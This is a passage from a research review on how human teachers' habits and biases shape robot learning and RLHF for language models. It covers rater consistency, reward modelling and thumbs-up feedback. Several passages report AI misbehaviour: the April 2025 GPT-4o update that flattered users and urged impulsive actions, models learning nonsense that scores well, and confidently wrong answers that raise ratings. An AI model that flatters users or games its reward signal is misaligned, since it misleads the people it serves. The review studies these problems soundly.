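3. A second part of the network has to recover the description from the labels and the predicted difference. This pushes the description to carry real information about the person's habits.
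4. For a new teacher, the researchers freeze the network and start from the average description of earlier teachers. They then adjust only the description, until the predictions fit the new teacher's calibration drives.
5. When the real teaching begins, the program adds the predicted difference to each label before the car learns from it.

Suppose someone turned the wheel to 130 degrees during calibration whenever 100 was right. If they later give a label of 65 degrees, the car should treat it as about 50.

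Seventy-six people supplied the data for training the network. Another 42 did the calibration and then taught the car by demonstration, with DAgger, and with MIND MELD, in random order. With MIND MELD, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with demonstrations. After seven rounds of teaching, every car trained with MIND MELD had reached the ball at least once, which neither of the other methods achieved at any point. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger increased with a teacher's tendency to react late, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.36).

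The correction brought the 42 new teachers' labels 37.6% closer to the right ones. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) had reported 63% in a pilot with 34 people. But the pilot tested the correction on a new drive by people whose other drives had trained the network, so 37.6% is the better estimate for a new teacher. That figure still comes from the calibration drives, which the researchers also used to work out each person's description. The driving results are stronger evidence, although most participants were students and the only task was similar to the calibration drives.

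Calibration requires 16 drives from the teacher, four of them for practice, before the car has learned anything. A questionnaire probably could not replace these drives. In the larger study, experience with video games was only weakly related to the descriptions learned for each person (ρ = 0.19), and in the pilot, none of the measured personality traits was significantly related to them. The designer also needs tasks with known answers, which are easy to make for a car in a simulator but not for a robot that tidies a living room to its owner's taste.

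The known answers come from a planner that accepts only one best route, so MIND MELD counts every departure from that route as an error. Schrum and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers the scenic route to the fastest one. MIND MELD could treat this preference as bad steering and remove it without the teacher seeing. *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction* (Schrum, 2023) still lists telling preferences from errors as future work.

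### A score for the teacher's examples

On the teacher's side, the obvious question is whether people keep teaching better once the help stops. Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, tested this with 32 people and a simulated pendulum with a motor. The pendulum had to learn how much torque to apply for any angle q and speed v, using the rule

torque = k sin q + d v

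The learner knows the form of the rule but not the numbers k and d. The teacher picks two situations, each a combination of angle and speed, and a program supplies the right torque for each, with a little noise. The learner can estimate k from the torque when the pendulum is horizontal and still, and d from the torque when it is swinging through the bottom. If the two situations are nearly identical, they give nearly the same equation, and a little noise can make both estimates very inaccurate.

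Aoyama and Howard turned this into a score. Each situation is a point with the coordinates sin q and v, scaled so that it lies no more than 1 from the origin. For two points at a distance of exactly 1, the score is

score = 100 × |sin ω|

where ω is the angle between the lines from the origin to the two points. Lines 10 degrees apart score 17, and lines at right angles score 100. The score doesn't depend on k or d, so a designer can offer it for skills that nobody has worked out in advance, as long as the learner uses a rule of this form.

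Everyone first taught two skills without help: a steady swing and a quick movement that doesn't overshoot. Then one group saw the score while teaching the swing again and could change its choices as often as it liked. The control group repeated the task without the score. Finally, everyone taught both skills again without help.

| Change in the average score | Trained group | Control group | p-value |
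|---|---|---|---|
| Swing, while the score was visible | +39 | −4 | 0.009 |
| Swing, after the score was gone | +3 | Not significantly different | – |
| Quick movement, after the score was gone | +35 | −1 | 0.029 |

The gain on the swing was gone by the end of the session, yet the same people had improved on a skill they had never seen a score for. Aoyama and Howard take the last row as evidence that people carry good teaching over to new skills. But if people had learned a general rule for picking examples, it should also have helped with the swing. With so few people and such varied scores, either result could be due to chance.

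People who can adjust their choices until a score goes up may also learn only to follow the score. Li and colleagues suspected this of teachers who watched an uncertainty graph. Better scores also did not clearly produce a better learner. The abstract reports that the learner's error fell by up to 66.5%, but the difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant while the score was visible (p = 0.062).

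### Questions that show people how to teach

A robot can also train its teacher through the examples it asks for. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou and Eiben, 2025), a simulated robot arm had to push a cube round an obstacle to a goal. It first asked for demonstrations that started close to the goal, then for ones that started progressively further away. Hou and Eiben expected this order to suit human teachers because people also learn from easy to hard, and because each request resembles the one before.

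Twenty-six people used a joystick to give ten successful demonstrations in each of four phases. They chose the starting positions themselves in the first and third phases and followed the robot's requests in the second. The fourth phase was a transfer test, in which they taught a version of the task with a second obstacle that the robot had never guided them through. For half of the people, the robot's requests moved from easy to hard. For the others, the robot used an existing method called EARLY and asked for demonstrations where it was most uncertain.

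| Median | Easy to hard | Most uncertain first |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts during guidance | 5 | 11 |
| Robot's success rate after guidance | 90% | 0% |
| Gain in success rate since before guidance | 15 points | 0 points |
| Robot's success rate in the transfer test | 45% | 0% |

The guided phase also took about 60% less time with the easy-to-hard order, probably in part because demonstrations that start near the goal are shorter. Eight of the 13 people in this group noticed that the robot was working outwards from the goal, and seven said they later chose their own examples that way. Only one of the 13 in the other group realized that the robot was asking about places where it lacked confidence.

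The success rates may overstate the benefit of the training, because Hou and Eiben trained each group's robots with that group's own algorithm, and the easy-to-hard algorithm is a better learner. When both algorithms learned from one expert's demonstrations, the easy-to-hard algorithm succeeded 100% of the time on the first task and over 90% on the task with two obstacles, while EARLY succeeded about 40% of the time on both. So the gap in the transfer test would probably have appeared even if nobody had learned anything about teaching.

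The gain of 15 points is better evidence, because the algorithm was the same before and after guidance. But people had given 20 demonstrations by the start of the third phase, and practice alone might have improved their teaching. A third group that repeated the task without requests from the robot would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

### Comparing by summed reward or by regret

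People who compare two behaviours also need a standard to compare them by. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, look at what happens when people use a different standard from the one the algorithm assumes. Most algorithms assume that people favour the behaviour with the higher summed reward, also called partial return:

summed reward = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

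Another possibility is that people judge how good the decisions were. Regret measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the highest return the learner could get from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the return if it takes action a there and acts optimally afterward. An optimal decision has a regret of 0.

In one of their examples, a car loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it is six moves from the goal, so the most it can still score is 44. We see two clips of three moves each. In one, the car drives towards the goal, and in the other it drives the opposite way and picks up a coin.

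| | Towards the goal | Away, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −3 | −2 |
| Best return still available at the end | 47 | 41 |
| Regret | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 | 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5 |
| Chance of being preferred, judged by summed reward | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, judged by regret | 99% | 1% |

(The chances come from the Boltzmann formula for preference comparisons with β = 1, using minus the regret in the last row.)

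If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes summed reward, it might fit their preference for the clip without the coin by learning a negative reward for coins, or a positive reward for the squares themselves on the way to the goal. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, earlier research found that regret described people's preferences better and led to learned rewards closer to what people wanted. A designer could switch to an algorithm that assumes regret. But summed reward is simpler to work with, so the researchers also tried to bring people's answers closer to whichever standard the algorithm uses.

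They tried this in three experiments. In the first, they displayed each clip's summed reward or regret next to it; in the second, they trained people to judge by one of the two; and in the third, they changed only the wording of the question. Displaying the values and training people both brought answers close to the chosen standard. Changing the question also moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some standards in some settings.

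The displays can't be used in practice, because the designer would already need the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training can be used, but its effect may not carry over to new tasks. In a follow-up, people trained on one task had to apply the standard they had learned to another, and for one of the standards their answers no longer conformed at all. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people found this too tiring.

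They also tested a third standard, the change in expected return, which differs from regret only when chance affects the outcome. Suppose entering a tunnel is the right decision, but the car comes out in the worst possible place. The regret is 0, but the change in expected return is negative because the outcome was bad. A teacher who scolds a robot for bad luck is using this third standard, and an algorithm that assumes regret would treat the scolding as evidence that the decision was wrong.

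### Clearer answers or different ones

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. In an experiment, researchers can check answers against a reward function they fixed in advance. A household robot is still trying to learn that function, so nobody can check whether training made a person's answers clearer or just different. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies by Treiman and others in which some people, without any training, changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them.

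Answers from trained people are also useful only with the algorithm the training was designed for. Someone who has learned to compare summed reward will prefer the clip with the coin, even though driving away from the goal was a mistake. If the designer later reuses that answer in an algorithm that assumes regret, the algorithm will treat the mistake as the better choice.

MIND MELD carries a similar risk, but it is harder to notice because the algorithm rewrites a person's wheel angles between runs without making any request the person could object to. Someone who has been through training at least knows they were asked to judge in a certain way, and can object.

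### Cost, new robots and frustration

The two approaches put the work on different people. MIND MELD needed 76 people before the first real teacher could benefit, and each teacher also had to complete 16 drives. That could be worthwhile for a company that sells thousands of identical robots. Training teachers takes less work from the designer, since the same score or question works for everyone, but every teacher has to go through it. The gain on the swing didn't last beyond one session, so teachers may have to repeat the training.

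A correction calibrated to a teacher's habit is accurate only while that habit stays the same. Schrum and colleagues assume that a person's style stays constant, but expect it to change over longer use. If the teacher who used to steer to 130 degrees learns to steer to the correct 100, an outdated correction will change that to about 77.

In principle, people can apply what they have learned to another robot, while a correction learned for a steering wheel is of no use for a robot arm. But there is little evidence that people do this, because Aoyama and Howard's second skill used the same pendulum and Hou and Eiben's second task used the same arm. Training that suits one robot can also be wrong for another. Starting near the goal helps a robot that practises outwards from there, but a robot that only copies will have no demonstrations from the rest of the table if its teacher stops early.

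Frustration depends a good deal on whether the learner visibly does as it's told. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, had people with no background in machine learning guide a character through a Minecraft maze with the arrow keys. People could see only part of the maze. Each of them taught four versions of the learner:

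- one that followed an instruction for one step
- one that followed it for five steps
- one that waited two seconds and then followed it for one step
- one that had only a 60% chance of following it

In two studies, with 24 and 30 people, the unreliable version got the worst ratings and frustrated participants much more than the others did. When people explained their frustration in the first study, 67% mentioned whether the learner had followed their advice. In the second, which added water that ended the attempt, 50% did.

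The delayed version had been the least popular in an earlier study by Krening and Feigh, where people could see the whole maze. In the partly hidden maze, however, people rated it about as highly as the versions that obeyed at once, and with the water it caused the least frustration, although it did somewhat worse at the task. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend a short delay when teachers can't see everything, to give them time to decide.

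This is a warning for designers of algorithms that discard advice rated as unreliable. A teacher who sees the robot disobey can't tell a sensible refusal from a random one. However, the learner in the maze disobeyed at random, and people might tolerate refusals that turned out to be right. MIND MELD avoids the problem by changing the labels without the teacher seeing it. Its teachers did the same work as with DAgger but reported a lower workload and more trust, presumably because the car performed better.

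Training seems to make less difference to frustration. Hou and Eiben found no significant difference in frustration between their two groups (p = 0.45), and many participants complained about the joystick. Teachers in Richter and colleagues' puzzle study were also about equally frustrated whether or not they saw how well they had conveyed their intentions.

### Correcting the labels and telling the teacher

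A robot that has worked out how its teacher errs can also give the teacher feedback. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) added this feedback to the driving simulator, and Schrum's thesis describes three studies of it. In the first, the robot told people whether they turned the wheel too far or not far enough. The second added feedback on whether they reacted too early or too late. People's demonstrations improved on both counts (p < 0.001). There is weaker evidence that the improvement carried over to a learner on new tasks (p = 0.045).

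Telling teachers about their habits makes outdated corrections a bigger problem, because the advice is meant to change those habits. Schrum and colleagues therefore added a network that estimates a teacher's errors during teaching, without known right answers. If its estimates are accurate, the robot can detect when a teacher no longer turns too far and stop compensating. People could also avoid repeating the calibration drives whenever their style changes.

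Spoken or written feedback also lets people disagree. A teacher who hears "you turn too far" can answer that she wants the car to keep well away from the wall, but the robot would still need a way to use that answer. *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025), a project by several of the same researchers, addresses the robot's side of this problem. It notes that people find it hard to specify their individual needs in advance, and proposes that a home robot learn what matters to its user from the times the user steps in.

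## What carries over to human feedback for language models

Many language models also learn from human judgements, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps, which in their most common form work like this:

1. Raters see a question with two answers and choose the better one.
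2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, to these choices. They commonly use the same formula as for comparisons of robot movements.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because without one it often learns to write nonsense that happens to score well.

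Suppose someone asks how to get rust off a knife, and raters prefer the answer that suggests vinegar to the one that suggests buying a new knife. That choice is used to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's later answers. The language model learns from those scores rather than directly from the raters' choice.

Someone teaching a household robot wants it to work and can watch it change. Language-model raters are paid to judge answers under instructions. The answers were usually written earlier, and raters rarely find out what their judgements changed. Developers usually collect new comparisons after some rounds of training, so there is still a feedback loop. In the grading by Dallas and colleagues, this loop updates at milestones, but a rater may have left before the next milestone.

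### How much training still rests on raters

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes two replacements for human raters. In AI feedback, a language model judges the answers. Verifiable rewards come from an external check, such as whether a sum is right. According to the survey, many systems keep some human supervision because an AI judge can be biased or overconfident.

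Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30 and an AI-generated one between one and two cents. For general questions, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 from an AI. They trained three open models on each kind of data. On general questions, the AI data did at least as well as the human data at every budget up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human comparisons, two of the three models beat the best result from AI data on general questions, but none did on summarising.

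Another AI judge scored these results, and it may have similar preferences to the one that labelled the data. On 50 comparisons per task, the scoring judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

It is hard to say what share of training at the big companies depends on raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several sources of reward, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, but doesn't give their weights. *Feeding the machine*, a press feature, reports insiders' rough estimate that companies spend over $10 billion a year on training data, including expert-written material as well as ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that human preferences are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

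### Which findings apply

Companies also collect reactions from ordinary users, such as a click on a thumbs-up. These reactions resemble robot teaching more than paid comparisons do, so more of the findings carry over:

| Finding from robot teaching | Paid comparisons | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| People praise more than they punish | Removed by the design | Plausible but untested |
| Feedback gets credited to the wrong action | Removed by the design | Shown again |
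| Feedback depends on how well the learner has been doing | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested |
| People give less feedback over time | Removed by the design, but careless answers may replace silence | Plausible but untested |
| Silence can carry a meaning | Removed by the design | Shown again |
| Mistakes are not independent | Shown again | Shown again |
| Standards change during teaching | Shown again, but not with paid raters | Plausible but untested |
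| Unintended cues carry information | Removed by the design | Shown again |
| Hard questions get unreliable answers | Shown again | Does not apply |
| Teachers adapt to what they believe about the learner | Mostly removed by the design | Plausible but untested |

Paid comparisons avoid several problems that arise when people teach robots. Both answers are complete, so a rater can't praise a step the model hasn't taken yet. The rater has to respond, and no camera records their face. Positive reward cycles also disappear if each answer gets exactly one score, because the model can't receive the same reward twice.

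### Thumbs-up data and the sycophantic GPT-4o

Asking raters to choose between two answers cancels out any tendency to rate everything highly, but the choice doesn't show how much better one answer is. Casper and colleagues give the example of one kind of answer that is always worth 1 and another that is worth 10, although raters notice its value only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worth 0. The first kind wins 60% of the comparisons, even though raters value the second at 4 on average.

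When people rate answers one at a time with a thumbs-up, their general tendency to praise stays in the data. This would do little harm if it raised every answer's score by the same amount, because the same answer would still score highest, but it does harm when it raises the scores of some kinds of answer more than others.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a deployed chatbot, describes several such patterns. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. They often reacted only to the final answer and not to the chatbot's clarifying questions, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. This resembles a Q-learner crediting a late reward to the wrong action.

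The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. Suppose 90% of reactions are positive in one and 60% in the other. A reward model can then predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer. The developers used these predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers, not to train the chatbot directly.

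Users also give feedback without meaning to. In a small study, the same developers found that predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation correlated highly with their reward model for preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists continuing a conversation and coming back the next day as possible signals, but uses a heart-shaped "Love" reaction because it is easy to interpret. However, most answers don't get a heart, and it is hard to tell why one is missing.

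In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, and OpenAI later said that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, including ones to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

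OpenAI doesn't report the ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs. It says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but not how much each contributed to the flattery. The case therefore suggests that training on users' approval can make a model worse, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT's users generally praise too much, as Sophie's teachers did.

Asking for comparisons might not have prevented the problem, because someone who enjoys agreement can also choose the more agreeable of two answers. Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good. The company says it measures such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

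### How often raters agree with themselves

Few robot studies show one person the same behaviour twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had first called an answer "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), which is hard to distinguish from a coin toss.

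These figures can be translated into the consistency C that Advise assumes. If someone expresses their steady preference with probability C each time, and the errors are independent, the chance of the same choice twice is

C² + (1 − C)²

A result of 68% gives C = 0.8, and 58.6% gives about 0.71. Averaging the two kinds of question would hide this difference, which matters when developers choose what to ask. Casper and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons that the reward model is uncertain about, but many of those will also be hard for people to judge, like the robot's two movements at 24 and 26 centimetres.

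Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100. In one, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The researchers also sorted 44 contradictory ratings of identical exchanges by their likely cause. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to people forming a preference on the spot. For example, someone might see a neutral reply about a celebrity as balanced one day and evasive the next. The classification is an interpretation, because the ratings alone don't show why people contradicted themselves. The 44 cases also leave out everyone who was consistent, so they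 don't show how common either cause is.

### How often raters agree with each other

In three earlier RLHF studies cited by Casper and colleagues, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. The rate was similar in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts, so even experts disagree where taste matters. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, although full agreement among five people is a much stricter test.

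*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers give no agreement figures in their methods sections, so the published range may not be typical.

In *TaP* (2025), AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while human raters agreed nearly 80% of the time. But two AI judges can agree because they make the same mistake. The study with five raters also found that an AI judge matched people best where people agreed with each other, so it helps least on questions where people disagree.

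### Tired raters and the order of answers

A bored Cobot user could stop giving feedback, but a tired rater with a quota has to click something, and the reward model is trained on that click as if it were a preference. Suppose people prefer one answer 95% of the time when they pay attention, but a fifth of all clicks are random. The share of clicks for that answer falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. With β = 1, the estimated difference in reward shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8, so the model still ranks the preferred answer higher but underestimates the difference.

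Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that some workers have used chatbots to do their work. Direct measurements of fatigue are scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 original judgements, or about 16%, but the reasons included incomplete pairs of answers as well as failed attention checks. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked raters over long sessions and reports that quality declined less with its own labelling method. This is weak evidence about fatigue in general, because each group had only five people and the paper was promoting that method.

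Raters may also favour whichever answer they see first. Developers can show the answers in random order, so that a shared preference for one position adds noise instead of consistently favouring one answer. Banerjee and colleagues did this for their AI judges, which can have the same bias. Casper and colleagues cite evidence of order effects in people's numerical ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing for order effects, but their two consistency experiments cover only repetition and wording.

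### Criteria that change while people grade

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners write criteria for a language model's output and grade examples as good or bad. The model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

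Two of the raters had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to accept output in which most entities were proper nouns. One of them also twice gave a bad grade to output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Those two grades would count in the rater's favour on a consistency check, although they didn't reflect what the rater thought.

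These practitioners set their own criteria and could change their grades later. Paid raters usually follow someone else's instructions. This may keep their standards steadier, or they may still reinterpret words such as "helpful" without saying so.

When raters relax a rule to fit the model's usual output, they seem to be judging the model against its own normal performance, as people did with the virtual dogs. But the first rule may also have been too strict. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the dog experiment with text. They would show each group of raters a series of poor, average or good answers, then ask every group to rate the same answer. None of the rater studies above did this.

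If raters do judge against the current model's usual quality, pooling their ratings over several versions causes trouble. Suppose a rating is an answer's quality minus the average for that version:

| Answer | Quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, worse answer | 2 | −1 |
| Old version, better answer | 4 | +1 |
| New version, worse answer | 6 | −1 |
| New version, better answer | 8 | +1 |

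A reward model fitted to all four ratings would score an answer of quality 4 higher than one of quality 6. If developers then use it to train the next version of the language model, it can reward that version for going back to the kind of answer that used to impress raters.

Comparisons within each version avoid this contradiction, because the rater applies the same standard to both answers. They still don't show whether 4 is better than 6, so the reward model can only estimate this from features the answers share. Pairs with one answer from each version would show which is better. Ratings of how strongly someone prefers an answer could also shift. A rater used to large differences might call a gap of two points "slightly better", then call the same gap "much better" once most answers are nearly equal.

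### What RLHF research takes from robot teaching

Casper and colleagues cite the work on TAMER and COACH only in passing, among examples of feedback on a scale. They don't cite the studies of Sophie's teachers and Cobot's users, or Griffith and colleagues' work on policy shaping. But the robot studies had already examined parts of three questions that Casper and colleagues list as open: which kind of feedback works best, how people's biases damage it, and how to select and train raters.

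They do propose a more realistic model of the rater. The usual model, simplified, is

feedback = f(rater, answer, noise)

with one rater standing for everyone. Theirs is

feedback = f(this rater, what the rater sees, context)

"Context" in the formula can include fatigue, changing standards and the quality of recent answers, but the formula doesn't specify how any of them changes the feedback. The robot studies could suggest some ways to model this, such as using the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior.

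Ghafouri and colleagues, writing three years later, draw mainly on survey research and psychology, which have long studied how wording and order change people's answers. But a survey question doesn't improve in response to the answers it gets, so studies of learners that improve from feedback are a better guide to how feedback changes during training.

### Whether errors average out

One objection to all this is that a company collects so many judgements that individual quirks cancel. For accidental clicks and personal tastes that point in different directions, this is largely right. Suppose each rater's score has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 20 points, and all raters share a bias b of 5 points. The typical error of the average over n independent raters is then

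√(b² + σ²/n)

This is about 5.4 points with 100 raters and 5.0 with 10,000. More raters remove the random error, but the shared 5 points remain.

Some biases seem to affect both robot teaching and feedback for language models. Casper and colleagues report that raters asked to pick harmless answers can come to prefer evasive ones. They also note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can raise their ratings, much as an attentive gaze made a robot seem to understand.

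Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters in the harm dataset gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Both figures may overstate the problem, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and removing raters at random would also change some verdicts. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

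Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the raters' shared bias if the judges have it too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that if raters' state while they work shifts their judgements in the same direction, the reward model will learn the shift. A language model trained with that reward model could then pass the shift on when it judges another model's answers. According to the paper, the size of any such effect is unknown.

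Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking raters by repeating a small share of the questions, which adds little work. This would catch people who answer at random, but not someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". That rater would answer consistently, like the teacher who praises the robot each time it puts the knife in the dishwasher.
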